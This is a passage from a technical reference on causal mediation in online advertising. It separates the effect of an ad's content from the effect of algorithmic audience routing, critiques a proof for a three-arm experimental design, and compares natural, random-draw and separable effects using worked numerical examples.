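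No experiment that assigns the drug and the clinic at random would reveal this error. Without a clinic, a randomly assigned drug would harm 20% of those who took it, the same rate as among people who bought it themselves. With a clinic, it would harm 10%, as in the trial. There is no confounding within either setting. Willingness affects drug use only outside the trial and vision only inside it, so it links what a person does in one setting to what would happen to that person in the other.

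Experts disagree about whether to assume that such links don't exist. Pearl's causal model assumes they don't, by treating the unexplained influences on different variables as independent. Robins's model makes no assumptions that span two settings, so in that model the absence of ordinary confounding isn't enough to derive the formula.

Andrews and Didelez give a similar example involving knee surgery, walking speed and quality of life. A hypothetical gene slows people down only if they haven't had surgery, and worsens scarring only if they have. They tried 327,680 combinations of plausible values to see how far off the mediation formula could be. With a yes-or-no outcome, the error in the direct effect never exceeded about 4 percentage points. But the effects were small too, and in one of the worst cases the true direct effect was −5.5 points while the formula gave −1.7.

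For advertising, this kind of confounding is probably a smaller problem than the ordinary kind. It arises only if, under version B, the policy selects on a trait that affects responses to A but not to B. A system that predicts responses to B is unlikely to do that, though it could by accident. The policy is more likely to select on traits that affect responses to both versions, as in the click example, and randomising the routing would reveal that problem.

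### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst who doesn't believe sequential ignorability holds can still report the range of indirect effects consistent with the data. But Imai and colleagues showed in 2013 that this range always includes zero when the mediator and outcome are binary.

The true effect of routing in the click example is +8 clicks, but the observed data are consistent with anything from −24, if none of the 400 women who saw version B would have clicked on version A, to +376, if all of them would have.

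Randomising who sees version A would narrow this a lot. We would then know that 48 of the 800 women (6%) would click on A if they saw it. The 400 women whom the system picks under B might include none of these 48 or all of them, so the effect of routing would lie between −24 and +24. Robins and colleagues give the general formula for such bounds, which allow for any link across settings. These bounds are often too wide to be useful. In the knee surgery case where the true direct effect was −5.5 points, Andrews and Didelez calculated bounds of −42 and +57.

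Some researchers replace the assumption about links across settings with the assumption that the treatment's effect on each person is the same at every value of the mediator. Andrews and Didelez note that such links do no harm if this holds. This can't help with adverts, because an advert's wording has no effect on someone who doesn't see it. If the wording's effect on each person were the same whether or not they saw the advert, it would have no effect on anyone.

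Sensitivity analysis measures how badly sequential ignorability would have to fail to change the conclusion. Imai and colleagues developed a version for linear models, in which the analyst assumes different strengths of hidden confounding between mediator and outcome and recalculates the effects for each one.

In the click example, let d be the difference in click rates that the two audiences would have shown if both had seen version A. The click rate rose by 2 points, so the content's share is 2 − d. Sequential ignorability, with gender as the only background fact, amounts to assuming that d is zero. The content's apparent benefit disappears if d is 2 and turns into harm if d is larger. The analyst has to judge whether the delivery system could have found an audience that clicks 2 points more often. That seems quite possible, since the system is built to find people who click and the starting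 rate was 6%.

A sensitivity analysis like this can show that a conclusion is fragile, but it can't determine the true value of d. Existing methods also deal mainly with ordinary hidden confounders. In 2020, Andrews and Didelez knew of no method for links across settings like the one in the river blindness example.

### Using the system's own randomness

Many delivery systems choose items partly at random, because they try out new items, run experiments on themselves, or sample from a list of good candidates. Athey and colleagues point out that each random choice is a small experiment on one person. A platform can learn from these experiments if, each time, it also records at least one item it could have shown instead and how likely that item was relative to the one it showed.

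Suppose the system now chooses between versions A and B for each of 800 women, half of them frequent clickers and half rare clickers. It gives version B to each frequent clicker with 75% probability and to each rare clicker with 25% probability. As before, the wording has no effect.

| | Saw A | Saw B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent clickers | 100 | 300 |
| Rare clickers | 300 | 100 |
| Clicks | 10 + 6 = 16 | 30 + 2 = 32 |
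| Click rate | 4% | 8% |
| Clicks after weighting | 40 + 8 = 48 | 40 + 8 = 48 |

The raw click rates make version B look twice as good as version A. To correct this, the analyst divides each click by the probability that the woman would see the version she saw. The 10 clicks from frequent clickers who saw A count four times each, because the system gave such women version A only a quarter of the time. After weighting, both versions have 48 clicks per 800 women. The analyst needs to know the probabilities the system used, but not which women are frequent clickers.

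The two items will rarely differ only in a headline. Athey and colleagues use the example of a language model that writes pitches for loan applicants, tailored to each potential lender. For each lender, the system picks at random between two pitches. To learn whether concrete pitches work better, the analyst keeps only the pairs in which one pitch is more concrete, because choosing between equally concrete pitches doesn't vary concreteness. The analyst then compares lenders who got the more concrete pitch with lenders who got the less concrete one.

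The result is an average over the lenders and the pairs of pitches that the system wrote for them. If concrete pitches also tend to tell more stories, the result includes the effect of the stories. Athey and colleagues describe it as the effect of content with more of the feature "as the deployed algorithm actually produces it". This is useful for a platform that wants to steer its algorithm towards concrete pitches, but less useful for a psychologist who wants to study concreteness alone.

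Few platforms record the probabilities, but a platform that can rerun the same system with the same inputs can estimate them afterwards. Counting how often each kind of item comes up in a fixed number of runs gives biased weights, because each weight is the inverse of an estimated probability. Athey and colleagues suggest rerunning the system until the kind of item the person saw has come up a set number of times, such as five or ten. The number of runs divided by that target is an unbiased estimate of the weight.

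The method requires the system to choose content partly at random. If the system almost always gives a person the same kind of content, that person's weight can become very large. The analyst then has to exclude such people, and the result no longer applies to them. If the platform has no probabilities and logs a runner-up chosen by a fixed rule, the analyst can't use that runner-up to infer what the person might have seen by chance.

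Even when it works, this method only compares the effects of two pieces of content on the people for whom the system was already choosing between them. The result is a kind of direct effect under the existing system for those people, not a natural direct or indirect effect. The comparison doesn't change the routing from what it would be under A to what it would be under B while holding the content fixed. Subtracting the result from the total effect in a two-arm test therefore wouldn't give the effect of the routing.

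A natural indirect effect needs a different log. Going back to the original two-arm test, suppose the system decides at random whether to show each woman the advert, and records the probability it used and the probability it would have used under the other version. Under A, both are 50% for every woman if the system ignores her type. Under B, they are 75% for frequent clickers and 25% for rare ones. The analyst can then weight each click in group A by the probability under B divided by the probability under A:

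m(B,A) = 20 × (75/50) + 4 × (25/50) = 30 + 2 = 32 clicks.

This correctly attributes all eight extra clicks to the routing. The calculation needs no assumption about hidden traits or links across settings, because the system's random draws are unrelated to how anyone would respond. It does require that everyone the system might pick under B has some chance of seeing the advert under A, and that the system doesn't change its behaviour during the test.

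Platforms have added similar randomness before. Athey and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which researchers randomised the positions of the top-ranked adverts on Bing. But only the platform can add the randomness and record the probabilities, so a city running a recruitment campaign, or an outside auditor, would need its cooperation.

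## The three-arm design and its proof

An advertiser who can't get a platform's routing probabilities could instead run the extra arm, in which the system reads version B while people see version A. Pal and Susarla offer a proof that the averages of this arm and the two ordinary ones give the natural direct and indirect effects without the assumption of sequential ignorability.

### Three groups and three assumptions

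The design places each eligible user at random in one of three arms.

| Arm | System reads | People see | Average outcome it should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | m(A,A) |
| 2 | B | A | m(B,A) |
| 3 | B | B | m(B,B) |

Arms 1 and 3 make up an ordinary A/B test, and arm 2 is the extra arm. In Pal and Susarla's experiment on Meta, version B contained a phrase aimed at women. In arm 2 that phrase appeared only in the advert's metadata, so people in arms 1 and 2 saw identical adverts. If Ȳ1, Ȳ2 and Ȳ3 are the average outcomes in the three arms, the estimates are:

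- natural indirect effect (routing): Ȳ2 − Ȳ1
- natural direct effect (content): Ȳ3 − Ȳ2
- total effect: Ȳ3 − Ȳ1

The first two always add up to the third because Ȳ2 cancels out. This holds even if something went badly wrong in arm 2, so a correct sum is no evidence that the split is correct.

The proof relies on three assumptions:

1. A1, random assignment. The arm a person is in is independent of all of that person's potential outcomes.
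2. A2, exclusion. The arm affects the outcome only through the content the person sees and the routing.
3. A3, successful manipulation. Routing in arm 2 has the same distribution as routing under version B.

The experimenter can guarantee A1 by randomising among everyone eligible, but this doesn't guarantee it among the people who end up seeing the advert. A2 would fail if, for example, the hidden phrase leaked into a preview that people in arm 2 could read. Pal and Susarla describe A3 as the only assumption specific to their design, and say that data can verify it. They suggest comparing the routing in arms 2 and 3 with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

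With the same total number of people, the extra arm makes the standard error of each difference between two arms about 22% larger than in a two-arm test. Pal and Susarla suggest putting twice as many people in arm 2 as in each of the others, because its average enters both the direct and the indirect effect. But if outcomes vary equally in all three arms, doing so gives the two effects the same combined variance as an equal split. The best ratio is about 1.4 to 1, which lowers the combined variance by only 3%.

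### The parallel design

Pal and Susarla model their design on the parallel design of Imai and colleagues, in which experimenters divide people at random between two experiments. In the first, they randomise only the treatment and observe the mediator. In the second, they randomise both. For a job advert, the experimenters in the second experiment would toss one coin to choose each person's headline and another to decide whether that person sees the advert.

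The first experiment measures how often the system shows the advert under each version. The second measures how people respond to each headline when chance decides who sees it. Imai and colleagues show that even both together don't give the missing mean, which in the notation used here is

m(B,A) = Σs E[Y(A,s) | S(B) = s] × Pr(S(B) = s).

The probability on the right comes from the first experiment. The expectation is the average response to headline A among people who would get routing s under version B. The second experiment gives only E[Y(A,s)], the average among everyone. The two averages match if the routing under B is unrelated to how people respond to A, but a learned policy is likely to break this condition.

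Imai and colleagues don't need the condition if treatment and mediator don't interact for any individual, but this fails for adverts, since an unseen headline has no effect. It isn't enough for the interaction to be zero on average. In one of their examples, the treatment switches the mediator on for the half of people who do better with it on, and off for the half who do better with it off. With the treatment held at one value, the change in the mediator raises everyone's outcome from 0 to 1. The parallel design still gives an indirect effect of zero, because the treatment doesn't make the mediator more common and the mediator doesn't help on average.

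The second experiment still narrows the range of possible answers. Imai and colleagues simulated a population based on a study of whether news stories change attitudes to immigration by making readers anxious. The true indirect effect under treatment was 0.30. Randomising the treatment alone left a range from −0.18 to 0.83, while the parallel design narrowed it to between 0.09 and 0.69, enough to show that the effect is positive but not to estimate its size precisely.

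Guanglei Hong suggested a refinement in the discussion published with that paper. Experimenters would use the first experiment to estimate the probability of each mediator value given a person's background facts, then randomise the mediator in the second experiment with those probabilities. With an advert, for example, people whom the system usually picks would also see it more often in the second experiment. After reweighting, the second experiment gives m(B,A) if the background facts capture everything that links the system's choices to people's responses.

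Having three groups isn't enough to avoid the problem. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, study surveys in which people choose between invented candidates. They ask whether a candidate's race affects votes directly or by changing what voters believe about the candidate's party. One group sees race but not party, and another sees both, with each assigned at random. The difference between the race effects in these groups mixes the indirect effect with an interaction, so Aklin and colleagues add a third group who guess each candidate's party but don't vote. This lets them estimate the indirect effect only under the standard mediation assumptions, because they never observe a guess and a vote from the same person.

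In the extra arm, by contrast, the experimenter leaves the routing to the system. A better comparison is Imai and colleagues' proposed variation on a well-known hiring study. In the original study, researchers sent employers invented résumés with typically white or African American names. Imai and colleagues would instead take real résumés from African American applicants and change only the names, so that each application keeps its actual qualifications. The statistician Fabrizia Mealli, although critical of natural effects in general, thought such designs most convincing in discrimination experiments like this one, where researchers don't have to manipulate people directly. Changing what an advertising system reads has the same advantage.

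### Testing the proof

Pal and Susarla state in Lemma 1 that the three differences between arms are unbiased estimates of the natural indirect, natural direct and total effects. The objections below are this reference's own.

The proof starts with arm 1, where each person's outcome is Y(A,S(A)). By A1, the people in arm 1 are a random sample of everyone eligible, so their expected average outcome is m(A,A). The same argument for arm 3 gives m(B,B). Both steps are correct.

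The third step concerns arm 2. Let S2 be the routing that a person gets in that arm. Written as sums, the argument has five lines:

1. E[Y | arm 2] = Σs E[Y | arm 2, S2 = s] × Pr(S2 = s | arm 2)
2. = Σs E[Y(A,s) | arm 2, S2 = s] × Pr(S2 = s | arm 2), by A2
3. = Σs E[Y(A,s)] × Pr(S2 = s | arm 2), by A1
4. = Σs E[Y(A,s)] × Pr(S(B) = s), by A3
5. = E[Y(A,S(B))] = m(B,A)

Line 1 splits an average into groups, which is always allowed. Line 2 replaces the observed outcome with the potential outcome for content A and routing s, as A2 permits.

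Line 3 removes two conditions at once, being in arm 2 and having routing s. A1 justifies removing only the first, because people were randomly assigned to arm 2 but the algorithm then determined their routing. The people it showed the advert to may respond differently from everyone else.

Line 4 follows from A3, but line 5 has its own gap. It equates the average response of everyone with the average response of the people the system would pick under B. This requires the independence condition from the parallel design, and Pal and Susarla don't justify that condition here. The rest of the proof subtracts one average from another and is correct if the averages are.

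For example, suppose there are 100 users, 50 who would click on the advert if they saw it and 50 who wouldn't. When the system reads A, it shows the advert to 50 random users, 25 of them clickers. When it reads B, it shows the advert to exactly the 50 clickers.

| Users | Number | See it when the system reads A | See it when the system reads B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickers | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Clickers | 25 | No | Yes |
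| Non-clickers | 25 | Yes | No |
| Non-clickers | 25 | No | No |

With content A on the screen throughout, clicks rise from 25 to 50, so the natural indirect effect is 25 clicks. If the system in arm 2 picks the 50 clickers, the experimenter will count 50 clicks there. Line 4 gives only 25 clicks, and so an indirect effect of zero, because it multiplies the average response to seeing the advert (50%) by the number of users who see it (half of them).

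A1, A2 and A3 don't determine how many clicks arm 2 will produce. In this example, A3 requires only that half the users in arm 2 see the advert. The system could pick 50 clickers, 50 non-clickers or any mixture. Arm 2 could therefore produce anything from 0 to 50 clicks with all three assumptions true, and the estimated indirect effect could be anything from −25 to +25. The test that Pal and Susarla suggest would not detect a problem if it compared only how many people saw the advert.

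Part of the trouble is that arm 2 in the proof differs from arm 2 in the experiment. When they set out the design, Pal and Susarla say the experimenter fixes each person's routing at a value drawn from the distribution under B. If the experimenter drew those values by lottery, line 3 would be correct, but line 5 would still fail. On Meta, the experimenter changes the metadata and the algorithm picks the people. Line 3 then fails, but the average in arm 2 is still m(B,A) if each person in that arm gets the routing they would have had in arm 3. The design can therefore work, even though this proof doesn't show it.

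Pal and Susarla partly acknowledge the problem. They note that their decomposition uses the overall distribution of S(B) instead of each person's own routing, and they call the result a "population-average natural decomposition". They add that an effect based on each person's own routing would need the cross-world independence assumption that their design is meant to avoid. This caveat fits the lottery but not an experiment in which the algorithm picks the audience. Their appendix suggests that the difference matters, because it attributes about 99% of the estimated routing effect on click rates to the algorithm picking different individuals of the same age and gender, although the routing effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

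### Natural effects and random-draw effects

The effect that a lottery would measure has a literature of its own. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Robins. Let G(r) be a routing value drawn at random from the distribution that routing has when the system reads r, among people with the same background facts X. The random-draw indirect effect, usually called "interventional", is

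E[Y(A,G(B))] − E[Y(A,G(A))].

Researchers adopted such effects because estimating them requires weaker assumptions. The method still works with intermediate confounders, such as the category visits at Etsy. It also needs no cross-world assumption, because a lottery breaks any link between a person's routing and responses.

But in advertising, that link is much of what the system contributes. Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, derive the difference between the two kinds of effect. When the mediator is simply whether someone sees the advert, and the analyst uses no background facts, their formula with content held at A becomes

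natural effect − random-draw effect = Cov(S(B) − S(A), Y(A,1) − Y(A,0)).

The covariance is positive when the new signal brings the advert to people who respond more than average. In the 100-user example, the signal adds 25 clickers to the audience and removes 25 non-clickers. The number of people who see the advert doesn't change, so the random-draw effect is zero, and the covariance is 0.25, or 25 clicks per 100 users.

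The random-draw effect can also overstate the natural indirect effect. Suppose that, of another 100 users, 50 would click on the advert if they saw it and 50 would never click. The system shows the advert to nobody when it reads A, and only to the 50 who never click when it reads B. Changing the signal produces no clicks, so the natural indirect effect is zero. A lottery that showed the advert to 50 of the users would reach 25 clickers on average, so the random-draw effect is 25 clicks. Yu and colleagues give an equivalent example in abstract form. Miles argues that a measure of mediation should be zero when the routing doesn't change any individual's outcome, and proves that the random-draw effect can be nonzero in such a case.

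Defenders of random-draw effects have replied that such cases are rare. Yu and colleagues quote VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2017), who thought only "extremely unusual settings" would produce a random-draw effect without a natural one. Yu and colleagues answer that the effect of a treatment on the mediator is often correlated with the effect of the mediator on the outcome. Their argument is especially strong for advertising, where policies are trained to produce that correlation.

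Random-draw effects also needn't add up to the ordinary total effect. If the wording makes no difference in the first 100-user example, an A/B test would show a total effect of 25 clicks, but the total would be zero with a lottery in every arm. Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in data from Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that gave poor American families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. They estimated a total effect of 0.084 on a mental health score, but a random-draw total of 0.002. They describe the estimates as purely illustrative because they couldn't use the restricted data that earlier researchers had.

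If only arm 2 used a lottery, the routing and content effects would add up to the ordinary total effect, but the split would be misleading. In the same example, arms 1, 2 and 3 would produce 25, 25 and 50 clicks. The experimenter would report a routing effect of zero and a content effect of 25, even though the wording had no effect and the system's routing produced all 25 extra clicks. Pal and Susarla's proof comes closest to describing this experiment.

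A random-draw effect also depends on the background facts the analyst uses. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains that natural effects are defined first for individuals, while interventional effects are defined for groups of people who share those facts. If the analyst uses no facts about the 100 users, the random-draw effect is zero. If the analyst knows who the clickers are and runs a separate lottery within each type, the effect is 25. The natural effect is 25 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on what the analyst knows.

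Random-draw effects still answer some practical questions. Pal and Susarla argue that policy usually needs to know how the two versions would compare if delivery were equal. A regulator considering a rule that showings within an age group must be random would want a random-draw effect. It includes changes in how many people of each kind see an advert, but excludes the system's selection of individuals within each kind. Complaints that a learned policy picks the wrong people are often about that selection.

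The natural effect includes the selection but doesn't separate it from changes in the number of showings. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, conclude that the natural effect is the most fundamental of the indirect effects they compare. But estimating it usually requires the untestable cross-world assumption, whereas a randomised trial can in principle validate a random-draw effect. Many researchers seem to want both advantages. Yu and colleagues cite a review of 16 applied studies that estimated random-draw effects, all of which contained statements that blurred the difference between random-draw and natural effects.

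### When the outcome is delivery itself

Auditors often care more about who saw an advert than about clicks, and Pal and Susarla's main outcome is the female share of impressions. In this reference's own analysis, this choice causes another difficulty. Once we know who saw the advert, we know the female share, whatever the advert said. In the simplest case, the outcome Y is whether a given woman saw the job advert, so Y and S are the same variable. If the routing is the same in arms 2 and 3, the outcome is also the same, so the content can't have a direct effect on it.

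Pal and Susarla propose to use the comparison of audiences in arms 2 and 3 to check A3 too. A difference in the female share therefore has two incompatible readings. When the comparison is used as a check, a difference means that the routing in arm 2 wasn't what it would have been under B. When it is used as an estimate, the same difference means that the content had a direct effect, which can be inferred only if A3 is true.

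Suppose women make up 40% of the audience in arm 1, 46% in arm 2 and 44% in arm 3. The 44% in arm 3 is the result of the system's routing under version B, so switching from A to B changed the routing's result by 4 percentage points. Pal and Susarla's formulas would instead give a routing effect of +6 points and a content effect of −2. The 2-point difference arises because the hidden phrase in arm 2 led to a different audience from the full version B. For this outcome, arms 1 and 3 give the whole effect of routing, and arm 2 shows only how well the metadata reproduced it.

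Pal and Susarla come close to saying this. They write that the comparison of arms 2 and 3 "audits assumption (A3)", and that the direct effect on delivery would be "exactly zero" if the algorithm had been in the same state in both arms. But they report the difference as a direct effect and offer two explanations for it. The visible phrase may have made the advert appeal to more older people, or reactions to it may have changed the algorithm's choices during the test. They think the second explanation fits their results better. Even the first must involve the algorithm, since one reader's interest can't put the advert on another person's screen unless the system responds to it.

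The content could have a direct effect on delivery if routing, S, were defined more narrowly as the choices the system would make from the signal alone, before anyone reacts to the advert. Later audience changes caused by people's reactions would then count as effects of the content. But the audiences of arms 2 and 3 could differ even if A3 were true, so comparing them would no longer test A3. An auditor would instead have to see the algorithm's internal state, which outsiders can't do.

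In a simulated auction with 10,000 users and 500 advertisers, Pal and Susarla define S differently again, as the amount of random error in the platform's predictions of who will click. Arm 1 has no error, while arms 2 and 3 have the same amount of error in the predictions for women. Wording has no effect on clicks. The female share rises from 43.1% in arm 1 to 61.5% in arms 2 and 3, and the estimated direct effect is −0.09 points, consistent with zero. Here they call the difference between arms 2 and 3 a placebo, a comparison that should show no effect.

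The gap in line 3 of the proof doesn't arise in this simulation, because S is set for the whole arm rather than chosen by the algorithm for each person. But the simulation makes A3 true by giving arms 2 and 3 the same setting, so it can't show whether a phrase hidden in metadata would make a live platform pick the same people as the full advert would.

The conflict goes away when the outcome is clicks or job applications, because the experimenter can check the routing by comparing audiences and estimate the content's effect by comparing responses. The check is still incomplete if it covers only age and gender, and it needs enough data to detect a difference that matters. In the Meta experiment, the margin of error on the difference in female share between arms 2 and 3 was about twice the estimated routing effect, so even an observed difference of zero would have been weak evidence for A3.

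## What the system reads and what the user sees as two separate treatments

The extra arm gives m(B,A), the mean outcome with the new signal and the old content, if each person in it gets the routing they would have had under version B. James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed a theory in 2010 that explains when this happens. It splits the treatment into parts that an experimenter can assign separately, rather than setting the mediator. Stensrud and colleagues later gave the effects of these parts their usual name, separable effects.

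### The nicotine-free cigarette

Robins and colleagues develop the theory with the example of a trial in which some smokers quit. Smoking causes heart attacks, partly by raising blood pressure. Suppose nicotine-free cigarettes will go on sale next year, and health officials want to know how many heart attacks would occur if every smoker switched to them.

Nobody in the trial smoked a nicotine-free cigarette. The smokers took in both nicotine and the other toxins in smoke, and the quitters took in neither. Suppose nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins don't affect blood pressure. A person on nicotine-free cigarettes would then have a quitter's blood pressure but a smoker's exposure to the other toxins. The natural direct effect requires this combination, and Pearl used similar stories to show that the effect matters in practice. Robins and colleagues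 noticed that creating this combination requires removing nicotine, not setting anyone's blood pressure. So they define the direct effect as the effect of the other toxins alone, and the indirect effect as what nicotine adds.

The officials may be able to predict the answer from the old trial. In an invented example, high blood pressure develops in 30% of smokers and 10% of quitters. Among smokers, 10% of those with high blood pressure and 4% of the rest have a heart attack, which makes 58 heart attacks per 1,000 smokers. The mediation formula combines the smokers' risks with the quitters' blood pressure: 10% × 10% + 90% × 4% = 4.6%, or 46 heart attacks per 1,000 people on nicotine-free cigarettes.

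Once the new cigarettes exist, a trial can check this prediction. If the trial showed 52 heart attacks per 1,000, either something unmeasured, such as diet, affects both blood pressure and the heart, or nicotine and the other toxins don't act as separately as the officials supposed. If an unmeasured factor like that is the only problem, 52 is the correct mean for the natural direct effect, because the trial measured the mixture directly.

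The same approach works for the river blindness example, where no trial that randomised the drug could reveal the error in the formula. Researchers could open the clinic to people who buy the drug for themselves, and count the cases. Robins and colleagues add that these people would have to decide whether to buy the drug before hearing of the clinic, because knowing about it might change their decision.

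### Two conditions for the extra arm

In an advert, the signal r corresponds to nicotine, because it should act only through the mediator, and the shown content c corresponds to everything else in the smoke. If version B represents smoking, the extra arm, with signal B and content A, resembles a nicotine patch on someone who has quit. The opposite combination, with signal A and content B, corresponds to a nicotine-free cigarette.

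Let S(r,c) be a person's routing when the system reads r and the person sees c, and let Y(r,c,s) be the outcome when the routing is s. Running version B in the ordinary way sets both r and c to B, so S(B) is short for S(B,B). The extra arm gives the natural effects if two conditions hold for every person:

1. The shown content doesn't alter the routing: S(r,A) = S(r,B).
2. The signal affects the outcome only through the routing: Y(A,c,s) = Y(B,c,s), so we can write both as Y(c,s).

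The outcome of a person in the extra arm is then

Y(B,A,S(B,A)) = Y(A,S(B,A)) = Y(A,S(B,B)) = Y(A,S(B)).

The first step uses condition 2 to drop the signal. The second uses condition 1 to replace the routing in the extra arm with the routing under the full version B. The result is the mixed outcome, which nobody in an ordinary test has. Because assignment to the extra arm is random, the average outcome there is m(B,A), and the differences between the three arms give the natural effects in the split where routing changes first.

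No step in the derivation depends on how a person's routing relates to that person's response, so the equality holds even if the system targets people who click. Robins and colleagues make the same point about hidden common causes of the mediator and outcome, which invalidate the mediation formula but not this equality. The derivation also supplies what Lemma 1 lacked. Condition 2 restates Pal and Susarla's exclusion assumption. Condition 1 is stronger than their third assumption, which requires only that routing in arm 2 have the same distribution as under B.

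Effects based on each person's own routing therefore don't always require cross-world independence, contrary to what Pal and Susarla thought. An analyst needs that assumption to estimate m(B,A) by combining groups that had different treatments, but in the extra arm the whole mixed outcome occurs in a single person.

Robins and colleagues also give a weaker pair of conditions, about groups instead of individuals, under which the two ordinary arms are enough without a third. One condition is that people with the same mediator value and the same remaining treatment have the same distribution of outcomes, whichever signal they had. A learned policy violates this condition. People who see advert A because the system read B will usually respond differently from people who see it because the system read A. The theory therefore supports running the third arm on a delivery platform, but not relying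 on the two ordinary arms alone.

### What matching audiences can show

Arms 2 and 3 have the same signal. Under condition 1, each person would get the same routing in either arm, so the two audiences should match apart from chance. A clear mismatch would disprove the condition.

A match on gender doesn't prove that the headline on the screen left the system's choice of audience unchanged. Suppose the system shows a job advert to 60 women and 40 men in both arms. In arm 3 the women are recent graduates, but in arm 2 the old headline on the screen has led the system to pick experienced workers instead. If 20% of those graduates and 10% of those experienced workers would apply after reading the old headline, m(B,A) should include 12 applications from women, but arm 2 produces 6. An experimenter who compared the audiences only by gender would find no difference, and would understate the routing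 effect by six applications and overstate the content effect by the same amount.

Comparing work experience would expose this error, and comparing more characteristics would expose others. But Robins and colleagues note that no comparison of groups can establish a condition about individuals, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

This is central to Chen and Lin's criticism of separable effects. They prove that if the conditions hold only for groups, the separable indirect effect can differ from zero even when the mediator transmits no effect for anyone. If the conditions hold for every individual, the separable indirect effect equals the natural one, but nobody can verify that they hold. Their argument limits how an experimenter may describe the result. Because the signal was randomly assigned, the difference between arms 1 and 2 is the effect of changing the signal, whether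 or not the two conditions hold. That is enough for an advertiser deciding what to put in the metadata, but an auditor who wants to attribute the difference to the platform's routing also needs the conditions to hold.

### When signal and content don't come apart

What the system reads from an advert and what the user sees are often the same text and picture, whereas nicotine and tar are different substances. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that an advert's image had a significant effect on who saw it on Facebook. It concluded that Facebook probably classifies images automatically and that this can skew delivery from the start of a campaign, so the skew need not come from users' reactions.

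If an experimenter puts version B's wording in the metadata but leaves version A's picture on the screen, such a system therefore receives a mixture of the two versions. As another example, suppose the picture doesn't affect whether anyone clicks.

| | Metadata | Picture that system and people see | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | A | A | 40 |
| Arm 2 | B | A | 46 |
| Arm 3 | B | B | 60 |

All 20 extra clicks come from the routing, 6 because of the metadata and 14 because the system classified the new picture. The three-arm formulas attribute only 6 clicks to routing and the other 14 to content. They understate routing's share here because the metadata and the picture shift delivery in the same direction. If the two shifted it in opposite directions, the formulas would overstate routing's share. With enough data, the experimenter would see that the audiences of arms 2 and 3 differ, but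 would still not know the right split.

Condition 2 fails when the signal changes what people experience. The new signal might lead the platform to put the advert lower on the page, attach a different label, or quote the reader a different price. People in arm 2 would then see something different from people in arm 1. If only the position changes, the experimenter could restore the condition by counting position as part of the routing. The indirect effect would then cover both who sees the advert and where it appears, so it would describe the delivery system as a whole without showing whether the system picked different people. A label or price that people read is more naturally part of the content, so the experimenter would have to hold it at version A in arm 2. A price that only the advertiser pays is less of a problem, because although it may change who sees the advert by using up the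 budget sooner, that change is part of the routing.

Routing usually has several parts, including how often each person sees an advert and at what time of day. The extra arm switches all of them together. To separate them, an experimenter needs a signal for each part, and each added signal doubles the number of arms. Robins and colleagues describe an eight-arm trial for a treatment with three parts.

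Even then, some effects cannot be separated. Suppose a single relevance score determines both who sees an advert and how high on the page it appears, and an auditor wants to measure the effect of the choice of people alone. The score would have to take its value under B when the system picks people and its value under A when it picks the position, but no assignment of signal and content can give one score two values. Such a variable is called a recanting witness. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) explains the name by comparing the variable to a witness who makes one statement about the first path and has to retract it for the second.

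### Placebos, lift tests and ghost ads

Medicine has long used this kind of design. A drug can work through its chemistry and through the patient's expectation of getting better. A placebo tablet creates the same expectation without the chemistry, so a trial that gives one group no tablet, one a placebo and one the drug has the same structure as the three-arm design. The difference between drug and placebo is the direct, chemical effect. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that researchers can estimate it without measuring anyone's expectations. Similarly, an advertiser can calculate the averages of the three arms without seeing the platform's routing, and needs routing data only to check condition 1.

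The design fails if the drug has a noticeable side effect, because patients can work out that they are taking it, and their expectations change. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006) gives this as a case where the trial no longer measures the natural effect. A delivery system that classifies the visible picture has the same problem, since in both cases the content itself affects the mediator. Some trials use active placebos, which imitate the side effects. Steen and Vansteelandt note that these don't strictly satisfy the conditions either, but come closer to the effect that researchers want. The counterpart in advertising would be a picture that the system classifies like version B's but people respond to like version A's.

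Didelez and colleagues offer a second example, in which managers consider CVs from men and women after researchers have marked every applicant as male. The managers' prejudice can't vary, so any remaining difference in promotions reflects qualifications. Didelez and colleagues think real manipulations that capture natural effects are rare. Online advertising may be an exception, because platforms already separate the auction from what the user sees.

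In a lift test, the system reads the campaign's advert, but people in the control group see a different one. Burtch and colleagues explain that Meta runs the delivery process for this group exactly as it does for everyone else, then removes the advert just before it would appear and shows the next-best advert from the auction. They liken this to the method in *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016), which identifies the people in the control group who would have seen the advert, on platforms that adjust delivery in real time. People who saw the advert differ from the control group as a whole because the system selected them, so the method lets researchers compare them with people in the control group whom the system would also have selected.

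A platform could build the extra arm by changing one step of a lift test. It would enter version B in the auction, then replace it with version A just before display. The system would then read all of version B, including the picture, which would solve the problem of the classified image. The platform would have to fix the advert's position and label separately, and later routing might still depend on whether people click.

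Burtch and colleagues found good balance in lift tests, but that is only weak evidence that the extra arm would work. Meta measures lift by comparing everyone assigned to the test group with everyone assigned to the control group, and random assignment balances those groups whatever the auction does. The extra arm needs the auction to pick the same people when a different advert is shown at the end, so the evidence would have to come from the people it picked.

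### What a fourth arm would add

The fourth arm has signal A and content B, like the nicotine-free cigarette. It measures m(A,B), the quantity needed in the job campaign example to split the effect in the other order and to calculate the size of the interaction.

It also provides a second test of condition 1, because arms 1 and 4 share a signal and so should reach matching audiences. This test could catch a problem that comparing arms 2 and 3 would miss, since the shown content might alter the routing only when the system reads A.

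Robins and colleagues mention a larger trial with six arms, designed by Stensrud and colleagues. Four arms assign the two parts of the treatment separately, in every combination, and the other two give the original treatment and its alternative whole. For an advert, the last two arms would be ordinary campaigns for versions A and B. If the ordinary B campaign did better than the arm in which the experimenter set both signal and content to B, the advert must have some other active part, such as the page that opens after a click.

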